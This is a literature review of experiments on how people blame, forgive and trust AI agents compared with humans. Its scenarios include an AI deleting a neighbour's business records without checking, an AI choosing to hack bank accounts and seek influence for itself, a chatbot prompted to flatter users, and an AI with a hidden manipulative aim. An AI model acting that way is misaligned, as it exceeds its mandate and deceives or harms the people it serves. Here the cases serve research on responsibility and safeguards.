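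After the process failure, people were most forgiving of the machine-like robot and least forgiving of the human:

| Rating after a process failure (1 to 7) | Machine-like robot | Humanlike robot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness | 4.07 | 3.74 | 3.35 |
| Expectation of redress | 5.03 | 5.52 | 5.62 |
| Dissatisfaction | 4.36 | 5.02 | 5.27 |

The differences between the human and the machine-like robot were statistically significant on all three measures. After the outcome failure, in which guests lost their room, there were no significant differences between the receptionists on any measure.

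The result for the process failure is partly due to how the comparison was set up. A passionless manner is rude in a person but normal in a machine, so the machine-like robot arguably did less wrong, and the errors were not equal by the earlier standard for fair comparisons. For the missing room, the receptionist, whether human or robot, probably had no part in losing the reservation, and the questions about forgiveness concerned the receptionist, not the hotel. People may therefore have had no reason to judge the three receptionists differently.

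Even so, the missing room is the better guide to a case like Leon's, because in both the customer did not get what they came for. Since there was no difference for the missing room, companies should be cautious about expecting leniency for a chatbot that fails at its main task. The leniency about manners also has a disadvantage for customers. Those who dealt with the machine-like robot expected less explanation, apology and compensation, so a company might get away with offering them less.

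Nearly all the experiments so far relied on imagined encounters, and people may be more patient in those than in real ones. In *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures*, Cai, Heo and Yan (2025) used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment to study whether chatbots or human agents are better at limiting bad evaluations after a failure, a question they describe as unresolved. In this kind of experiment, a hidden person operates what participants take to be a machine, so researchers can stage a live failure and control what the supposed machine says, which would be difficult with a real chatbot.

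### Who handles the complaint

*Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026) reports three experiments with Chinese participants, with 1,755 valid responses, on whether customers forgive more readily when a chatbot handles their complaint than when a human does. In every scenario, the original failure was the same whether a chatbot or a human handled the complaint, so the experiments compare how chatbots and humans repair a failure and do not show how people judge a chatbot's own mistakes.

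Whether customers forgave more after a reply from a human than from a chatbot depended on what they had lost. In the first experiment, hotel guests had either had their luggage damaged or dealt with staff who had a poor attitude. Guests with damaged luggage forgave about equally whether a human (4.39 out of 7) or a chatbot (4.32) replied, but guests who had faced a poor attitude forgave more when a human replied (4.24 against 3.53). A second experiment, about taxi rides, found the same pattern, and people whose needs had been ignored felt that a human gave them more emotional support than a chatbot did.

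Together with Huang and Lo's results, this suggests that people mind a machine's lack of warmth only when they need comfort. Guests forgave a machine-like robot for being cold, but a chatbot was poor at comforting a guest whom someone else had slighted.

The third experiment also varied how serious the error was. When a takeaway restaurant had left out a free item, forgiveness was about the same whether a chatbot or a human replied. When it had left out food that the customer had paid for, forgiveness was 4.48 after a reply from a human and 3.69 after one from a chatbot. The gap was similar when the restaurant had been rude. A company could therefore gain some leniency because a machine made the error, then lose it by having a machine answer the complaint. The experiments varied only who replied, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

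## Experiments on dividing fault among machine, user, company and victim

Most of the experiments on service failures gave participants one or two parties to blame, such as a receptionist and a hotel. When an AI system does serious harm, more parties may share the fault, including the company that built or deployed the system, the person who gave it instructions, the colleague who worked alongside it, and the victim, who may have been careless. If people blame the AI less, they may blame one of these others more.

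Participants in the experiments below all knew which party was an AI. The results therefore show how people divide blame when they know this, but not how disclosure changes blame.

### Mock jurors and a party nobody can sue

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 US adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records. The victim lost $100,000 in every case:

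- A fan used an AI tool and other software to clone an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince the influencer's husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with kidney disease followed a friend's advice to fast, on top of a diet plan that the friend had got from an AI.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI for feedback, and the AI later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
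- A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

Before judging, participants learned three tests for what the researchers call legally relevant fault: whether a careful person would have acted differently, whether the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. The percentages they gave are therefore closer to a legal verdict than to a rating of moral blame.

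In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI more often in the cases about the novel (40% of records) and the deleted files (37%) than in those about the fake kidnapping (16%) and the diet (10%). Nguyen and colleagues had written the last two cases so that the company's product did not cause the loss.

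Participants who blamed the AI had different ideas of what it was. One treated it more like an independent contractor, giving it 65% of the fault for the lost files because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another treated it more like a badly trained employee, giving it a smaller share of the fault for leaking the novel because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

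These differences had little to do with how much of a mind people saw in AI. The share of fault people gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Participants rated everyday AI systems rather than the ones in the cases, so these figures may understate the connection.

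### Where the AI's share goes

In the second phase, participants learned that the AI can't legally bear fault. They then divided the fault again, this time among the victim, the company and the user. They could see their earlier answers, so any changes were not due to forgetting them.

How much fault shifted to the wrong party depends on who should have received the AI's share. One view is that the company should take all of it, as an employer usually does for an employee. By this standard, fault shifted to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73%), because part of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both.

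The alternative is to scale up the three remaining shares in proportion, as American courts commonly do when one of several wrongdoers can't pay. A victim with 10% of the fault then ends up with slightly more, because the total must still be 100%. Only shifts beyond this proportional change count, and they occurred in 26 of 95 records (27%). The calculation leaves out two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because the other shares were zero and couldn't be scaled up.

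Three participants who judged the case of the leaked novel first gave the author who lost the book deal 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. When the AI could no longer be assigned fault, they reassigned its share in different ways. One gave all of it to the company. Another raised the other three shares proportionally. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%, even though fewer parties now shared the fault.

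The table shows how much the author would receive under each allocation of fault, given two common rules: the author's own share reduces the compensation, and each defendant pays only for its own share.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Author | Company | Editor | Author receives if both pay | Author receives if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
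| Scaled up all three shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Shifted fault to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The author recovers $15,000 less under the third participant's allocation than under the first's if both defendants can pay, and $25,000 less if only the company can. Assigning more fault to the user can therefore hurt the victim as much as assigning more to the victim, because an individual is less likely than a company to be able to pay.

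Other rules change the result. Under joint and several liability, the author can collect the whole award from any defendant who bears some of the fault, so the company would owe $75,000 under the third allocation even if the editor had no money to pay. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing, so the author would get no award under any of the three allocations.

The participants who shifted fault may not have been wrong to do so. About 25 of the 97 records in which participants blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and diet cases, where the facts did not connect the company to the loss. A participant who had given the AI a small share of the fault in one of those cases had some reason not to pass it to the company. The percentages also leave out participants who never blamed the AI. Fault shifted in 18% of all 389 usable records by the stricter standard and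 in about 7% by the proportional one.

The experiment also had no group that divided the fault again with the AI still included, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. Nguyen and colleagues did not test removing a human party, such as an employee with legal immunity, so their results can't show that people treat the share of fault left by an AI differently from the share left by a person.

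Hindsight may explain some of the shift towards victims. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes research in which people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and so blame the victim. For example, emailing the novel as an ordinary PDF looks reckless once it has leaked. A juror deciding where to assign 15% of the fault can easily find such reasons to blame the victim, since each victim in the four cases could have prevented the loss with a little more care.

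### Jurors who can see the money

In the third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what the victim would receive. A third of them learned rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The rest learned one rule with a threshold, where a single percentage point can decide whether the victim gets nothing or whether one defendant may have to pay every defendant's share.

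Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to adjust their findings to get the victim past the cliff, but few did. Fault crossed the threshold in 10 of the 258 records with a cliff (3.9%) and in 3 of the 131 without one (2.3%). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together, they raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, though the margin of error barely excludes zero.

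The jurors who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, the lowest figure that would make it liable for the full award. This juror had first assumed, with no support in the case, that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript was safe. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons for both figures.

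These results suggest that courts can't count on jurors to notice that a victim is losing money and move the fault back. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should apply joint and several liability to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault on the company's part to trigger the rule. The rule would protect victims when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. A victim with 25% of the fault still loses a quarter of the compensation, however rich the company is. Fault shifted only to the victim in 23 of the 97 records.

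### Sharing the fault with an AI colleague

An employee who works with an AI is in a similar position to the user in many jury cases. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, on how a mistake affects such an employee. In each study, a team of two at a bank processed loan applications. One member was human, and the other was either human or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the researchers did not say which member was at fault.

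Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the first human and the teammate, from 0 (entirely the teammate) to 100 (entirely the first human). In some studies participants imagined being the first human, while in others they judged someone else.

| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | Teamed with AI | Teamed with human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discriminatory lending | Own | 47.8 | 40.8 | +7.0 |
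| 2: Falsified financial records | Someone else's | 64.6 | 51.4 | +13.2 |
| 2: Wrong file numbers | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 | +11.1 |
| 3: Loans that clients couldn't afford | Own | 58.9 | 48.5 | +10.4 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Own | 55.6 | 45.3 | +10.3 |
| 4: Discriminatory lending | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 | +9.0 |

Nyilasy and colleagues report that people held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI. For the falsified records, the averages in their text give a difference of 13 points rather than 14, which fits their overall estimate better.

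The effect was about the same for a serious offence as for a filing error. It also held when people judged themselves, though they still showed some self-serving bias. In the fourth study, they gave themselves about nine points less responsibility than they gave someone else in the same position, whichever kind of teammate they had.

Even when people blame a human more for working with an AI than with another human, they may still blame the AI more. In the first study, participants who worked with an AI gave themselves 48 points and the AI 52. With a human colleague, they gave themselves 41 and the colleague 59. In the other studies, the human in the human-AI team received more than half of the points, although the stories gave no reason to suspect either member. In such cases, the human may end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

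The slider didn't let participants blame the bank, the company that sold the AI or the manager who had set up the team. Someone who thought an AI can't be responsible for anything had to move the slider towards the human, even if they thought no worse of the human than before. The results therefore don't show whether participants blamed the human more or the AI less.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their predictions and analyses, but they found the same effect four times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All the studies used written scenarios about bank loans, and a real employee who could lose their job might be less willing to accept responsibility.

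### Autonomy or mind

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In their account, people see an AI at work as bound by its instructions and its role, so they assume that the human was the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second study, participants saw the human as having more autonomy relative to a teammate when that teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility, or a little under half.

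Perceived mind did not explain the effect. In the fourth study, participants rated the AI as having much less of a mind than a human colleague, based on questions about whether it could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. But their ratings of the teammate's mind did not predict how they divided responsibility. The researchers also ruled out the idea that people take responsibility because AI threatens their sense of their own worth.

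The comparison between autonomy and mind was not quite fair. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, using the same kind of sliders between the two teammates. Someone who had just moved the responsibility sliders towards the human might move the autonomy sliders the same way, whatever they thought about autonomy. Participants in a different study rated mind on an ordinary seven-point scale, and only for the teammate. A fair test would measure both in the same study and in the same way.

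Other research suggests that perceiving a mind in an AI affects blame more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite work by Joo (2024) in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. But the weak correlations among the mock jurors support Nyilasy and colleagues, as does an experiment by Furlough and colleagues that Stedtler and Leventi summarise. People in that experiment blamed a robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings when it seemed to have no autonomy, but almost as much as they blamed its human partner when it seemed autonomous.

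### When the AI chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado tested autonomy more directly by varying how much an AI decided for itself. Participants from the UK and the US read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user. In one version, the user told the AI to break into the accounts for money. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose the hacking. In a third, he only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decided on its own that money would give it influence.

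Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one did not require them to excuse the other.

| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of how much each had caused the losses followed the same pattern. When the AI chose the hacking, people held it responsible for more of the harm than the user, the reverse of the result for most of the bank teams. This is probably because participants who read about the bank teams were not told who had made the mistake and had to guess, while Carro and Lagnado told theirs that the AI had chosen to commit a crime. People seem to assume that the human was in charge unless they have evidence that the AI was.

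However, participants blamed an AI that set its own goal no more than one that chose only the method, so blame does not rise steadily with autonomy. Perhaps they cared most about who had decided to break the law, and in both versions that was the AI.

If people judge an AI by how much it decided, telling customers that an agent is artificial gives them only part of the information they need. They still don't know whether it followed a script, applied a manager's rule or chose an action that nobody expected. They have to guess, and depending on their guess, they could blame the AI, an employee or the company.

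Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money quickly and he decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown 94 points of blame for the hacking, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. They gave the AI 26 points for its vague instruction, compared with 50 for Brown when he had given it. Participants therefore blamed the AI less than a human in the same role, but when the AI chose the crime, they still blamed it more than the user.

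### Adding the developer

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, which had failed to do proper safety tests before release. Brown again asked only for money, and the AI again chose to hack. The figures for the story without a developer come from the earlier experiment.

| Party | Blame without a developer | Blame with a developer | Causal role without a developer | Causal role with a developer |
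|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 36 | 51 | 38 |
| AI | 74 | 68 | 80 | 73 |
| Developer | – | 82 | – | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer most, although it was further removed from the crime than the AI. Compared with participants who read the story without a developer, they judged the user significantly less harshly, but not the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party mainly changes how people judge the humans. They see this as evidence against a "responsibility gap", in which nobody seems answerable for what an autonomous system does.

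There is only weak evidence that including a developer lowered ratings of the user more than ratings of the AI. Ratings of the AI fell about half as much, and the difference between the two drops was not significant. The drop for the user was only just significant for blame (p = 0.044) and causal role (p = 0.040). The stories also differed in other ways. In the version with a developer, Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse, so the developer's true effect on the user's blame may be larger than the measured one.

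The developer's negligence did little to reduce Brown's blame when he had ordered the hacking himself. The developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame and still gave Brown 88. A company's carelessness seems to excuse a user who made an innocent request, but not one who set out to commit a crime.

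Describing the AI in more detail can also reduce the blame its user receives. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model, which planned the hacking, and a separate tool, which carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell to 28, although nobody in the story had acted differently, while the two components received 70 and 79. The way a company describes its product after an accident could therefore influence how much blame its customers receive.

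Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed the developer heavily, but many mock jurors did not give the company the AI's share of fault. The two findings are compatible. Carro and Lagnado told participants what the developer had neglected to do, which gave them a clear reason to blame it. Jurors had less reason to blame the company, particularly in the two cases where it had no part in the loss. Their percentages also had to add up to 100, whereas participants who used separate scales could blame a new party without blaming the others less.

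### The disagreement over automated cars

Research on car crashes seems to give contradictory answers about whether people blame machines less than humans. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared a mistake. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed a machine driving alone slightly more than a human.

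In experiments by Awad and colleagues, people judged stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. People blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human (53 out of 100) or a machine (50). In other stories, both drivers made a mistake: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. People then blamed the machine less than the human, whichever was the main driver.

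The following ratings from the second study combine blame and causal responsibility for crashes in which nobody took the action that would have saved the pedestrian. The figures for humans were calculated from the study's regression results.

| Who controlled the car | Rating of the machine | Rating of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 76 | – |
| Machine as main driver, human as second | 60 | 70 |
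| Human as main driver, machine as second | 49 | 73 |

The machine's blame rating was 16 to 27 points lower when a human driver also made a mistake. The machine also got less blame when its partner was human than when a machine filled both roles, although a machine in both roles has made both mistakes and arguably deserves more blame. People rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so competence did not explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

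These participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the human without excusing the machine. Awad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a fall in blame for the machine. This suggests that part of the effect in the bank teams may also come from leniency towards the AI, which the sliders recorded as extra responsibility for the human.

Franklin and colleagues ran two studies, with 198 and 317 people, in which every car had a single driver. Each participant read several stories about crashes and judged either a human driver or a machine. The situations were simple or complex, and the second study added novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. People blamed the machine slightly more overall, but in the second study the difference was inconclusive for simple situations. The situation affected blame much more than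 the type of driver did. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

Participants blamed the machine more even though they thought machines were more likely than humans to make mistakes in these situations and that the situations were harder for machines. The extra blame therefore did not come from overconfidence in the machine. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard anyway. People who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

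The number of drivers at fault explains much of the disagreement. When a machine and a human driver share a mistake, people seem to prefer to blame the human, an option they don't have when the machine drives alone. The two teams' findings still differ for single mistakes, where one team found that people blamed the machine slightly more and the other found no significant difference.

The way the researchers asked about blame may account for that. Awad and colleagues averaged ratings of the car and the company that made it, so someone who blamed the company at 80 and the car at 20 would have given the "machine" a score of 50. Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver, so the same person might have answered 80 because there was no other way to blame the company. Their participants also each judged either a human or a machine driver and could not compare the two. One group may use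 a rating of 70 to mean "bad for a machine" and the other to mean "bad for a person." An experiment could test these explanations by using a single driver in every story, asking about the driver and the manufacturer separately, and having some participants judge both kinds of driver.

Awad and colleagues see their pattern in the public reaction to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the system nor the driver braked for a truck crossing the road. The press focused on the driver and reported a rumour, for which investigators found no evidence, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards the makers of cars that share control with a human, and suggest that federal safety rules may work better than lawsuits. Franklin and colleagues, by contrast, worry that harsh reactions to crashes will discourage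 people from using automated cars. Both could be right about different cars, since manufacturers may face too little pressure over cars that a human is supposed to supervise and too much over cars that drive without supervision.

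## Experiments on reliance after errors and warnings

People can blame a machine less than a human for the same error and still be quicker to stop using it. Disclosing that an agent is artificial could be useful even if it didn't affect blame, as long as it helped people accept the agent's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

Some of the experiments below track trust in an agent that people know is a machine as it makes mistakes. Others add labels, warnings or explanations and measure what people think of an AI or how far they follow it. None tests the effect of disclosure by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers with and without an identity label.

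### Abandoning an algorithm that errs

The best-known experiments on trust after errors predate language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people at a university laboratory to act as MBA admissions officers. The participants used data such as test scores and interview ratings to forecast how successful real past students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts.

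In a practice stage, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, and some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results. Others did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had to bet on either their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts missed by an average of 22 percentiles, and the participants' own by 27. Participants would have earned $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, and their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

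Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as they did. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one study.

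Watching the model err made some beliefs more accurate and others less so. In the airline study, the control group, who had not seen the model perform, expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got 6. People who had watched it expected 15 or 16. But watching it also led people to overestimate its typical error by more. That error was 4.3 ranks; the control group estimated 5.1, and people who had seen both forecasters estimated 6.5. Those who had watched the model still thought, on average, that it was more accurate than they were, so lower expectations alone do not explain why so many bet against it.

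Beliefs about learning may explain the loss of trust better than the argument that a large loss can be rational after a single error. That argument does not fit well here because participants saw ten or more forecasts, and many could compare the model's record with a worse one. Participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have seen the model's errors as permanent and their own as temporary. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research by Berger and colleagues (2021) that fits this explanation, in which errors did not reduce reliance on an algorithm more than on a human if the algorithm could learn.

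The bet measured reliance with money at stake, but it could not show whether participants would keep good forecasts and reject bad ones, because they had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Participants also knew throughout that the forecasts came from a model, so the experiments did not test the effect of disclosing that an agent is artificial.

In three follow-up studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting people modify forecasts can increase reliance, but it improves discrimination only if they change the forecasts that are wrong.

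The 2015 experiments also differ from conversations with current chatbots in that participants saw the true result after every practice forecast, whereas chatbot errors often go unnoticed. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. If so, the greater danger may be that people rely on chatbots too much, rather than give them up too easily.

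### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Some errors damage confidence in an AI more than others, and not always for good reason. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study of people's expectations of AI. In its laboratory experiments, people assumed that what is hard for a human is also hard for an AI, so they concluded too much about the AI's general ability when it failed at tasks easy for humans and expected too much of it when it succeeded at hard ones. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users made a related mistake by drawing strong conclusions from unhelpful answers that looked less human than other, equally unhelpful ones.

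This helps to explain why knowing that an agent is artificial may not help people spot its errors. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may still give accurate advice about a tax form, and one that passes a law exam may still invent a court case. A user who has just learned that "Leon" is a chatbot should stop predicting Leon's errors from what people find hard. The people in these experiments knew they were judging an AI and still made predictions this way. They needed to know which tasks are hard for this AI, and nobody can work that out just from knowing that it is an AI.

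### Whether humanlike agents keep trust for longer

Disclosure might instead help people notice when an agent gets worse, by making it seem less human. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave participants advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. In three experiments, they found that trust in the more humanlike agents broke down less easily, especially when people were more uncertain. The differences largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair trust in a humanlike way.

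This effect, called "trust resilience", can be a disadvantage despite its name. An agent whose advice has become unreliable deserves less trust, so the more slowly people withdraw it, the worse their calibration becomes, unless they trusted the agent too little to begin with. On this reading, disclosure could improve calibration by making an agent seem less human.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, gives little support for that hope. Sixty people worked through 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed the meaning, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The sample was small,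 but each person dealt with all four agents, which makes the comparison more sensitive. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on videos of agents, similarly concludes that people may base their trust more on how well an agent performs than on how human it looks or acts.

An agent's manner can also keep trust steady when its performance varies. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, had 198 people watch an animated character try to identify animals in photographs over five rounds. It might get all three animals right in one round and all three wrong in the next. For half of the participants, the character used gestures and comments on its own performance to appear empathetic, and their trust changed less between rounds than that of the other half.

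Tsumura and Yamada regard this stability as a step towards appropriate trust. It could be, if participants were estimating the character's average accuracy over all the rounds. But the stability also means their trust followed the character's performance less closely. The experiment measured only stated trust, and participants never had to decide whether to accept an answer.

### From one AI's failure to all AI

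When an agent is labeled as artificial or human, people may also judge it by what they have heard about others of its kind. Longoni and colleagues studied this in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care the state cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

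People who read about an algorithm rated the chance of mistakes in Kentucky at 5.32 out of 7, compared with 4.84 for those who read about a person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another experiment, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised as much as low scorers.

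Longoni and colleagues argue that people think algorithms are more alike than humans are, and so treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about others. To test this, they had 403 people read about miscalculated unemployment benefits in Michigan and judge the risk of the same error in Arkansas. Some also read that the systems in different states had very little in common.

| Information about other states | Algorithm likely to fail (out of 7) | Person likely to fail (out of 7) |
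|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Systems have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The extra sentence removed most of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A general dislike of algorithms can't explain this result, because it should have affected the ratings in both rows. The result also shows that more specific information can undo an inference people draw from the category alone.

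Human involvement had a similar effect. Participants rated the risk of error at 5.39 when an algorithm decided alone and at 4.30 when it only assisted a person. The second rating was no higher than the 4.60 for a person working alone. Participants knew nothing about how well the assisted person checked the algorithm's work, so their confidence may not have been justified.

Learning that an agent is artificial should make its errors seem more likely to someone who has heard about an AI failure elsewhere. Longoni and colleagues regard this as overgeneralisation, since government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers. The inference is sounder when two companies' chatbots run on the same language model, because the model may well make the same mistakes in both places. Customers usually can't tell from an identity label whether two chatbots share a model.

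The experiments measured how much people expected failure, but not whether they could tell a right decision from a wrong one. Lower expectations may still affect what people do. Participants who read about an algorithm's mistakes said they would be less likely than those who read about a person's mistakes to apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection if their own state used an algorithm. Someone who does not apply for this reason avoids the system's errors but also loses any correct decision it might have made.

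### Labels that change opinions but not influence

Knowing about an AI's errors can thus make people trust it less without showing them where it is wrong. Labels and warnings are meant to make people careful before an error occurs. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested them against sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong.

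In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

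Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of each banner compared with no label, in standard deviations. "Moral trust" covers qualities such as sincerity, and "performance trust" those such as reliability.

| Banner | Moral trust | Performance trust | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
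|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Sycophancy warning and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain identity label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Most participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, as nearly everyone did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a similar label. The sycophancy warnings lowered trust a little, made the chatbot seem less objective and made people less inclined to use it again. But neither warning had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

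Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them. Their evidence is strongest for willingness to repair, where the effects were close to zero. For people's belief that they were right, the estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are not much smaller than the −0.11 for performance trust, and the margins of error allow for effects as large as −0.19 and −0.20. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, but a reduction of that size would give most people little protection.

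One possible reason is that participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for during the conversation as those who saw none, and flattery may work through that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that one has flattered them.

The experiment did not measure whether the warning helped participants tell deserved support from undeserved support. The chatbot took every participant's side, and some of them presumably had behaved well. A warning that made everyone less sure of themselves would have helped the people who were in the wrong and misled the rest. A study by Puppart and Aru (2025), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing this. It found that a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

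*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis on false memories, reports a similar gap between trust and influence. People watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with misleading details, supposedly prepared by a robot. Whether the robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the experiment drew attention to how much they trusted the robot. The experiment tested how people respond to wrong information, but it varied the robot's appearance, not whether people knew it was artificial.

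### Exposing manipulation as it happens

A far more detailed kind of disclosure did reduce an AI's influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and the motive it might serve.

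In the ordinary chat, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the AI was steering them, compared with 3.3 points with the disclosures. Participants given the disclosures also had much less trust in the AI's good intentions (3.51 out of 7, versus 5.02) and were less inclined to act on its advice. Both groups' confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount, so the disclosures did not simply leave people unsure.

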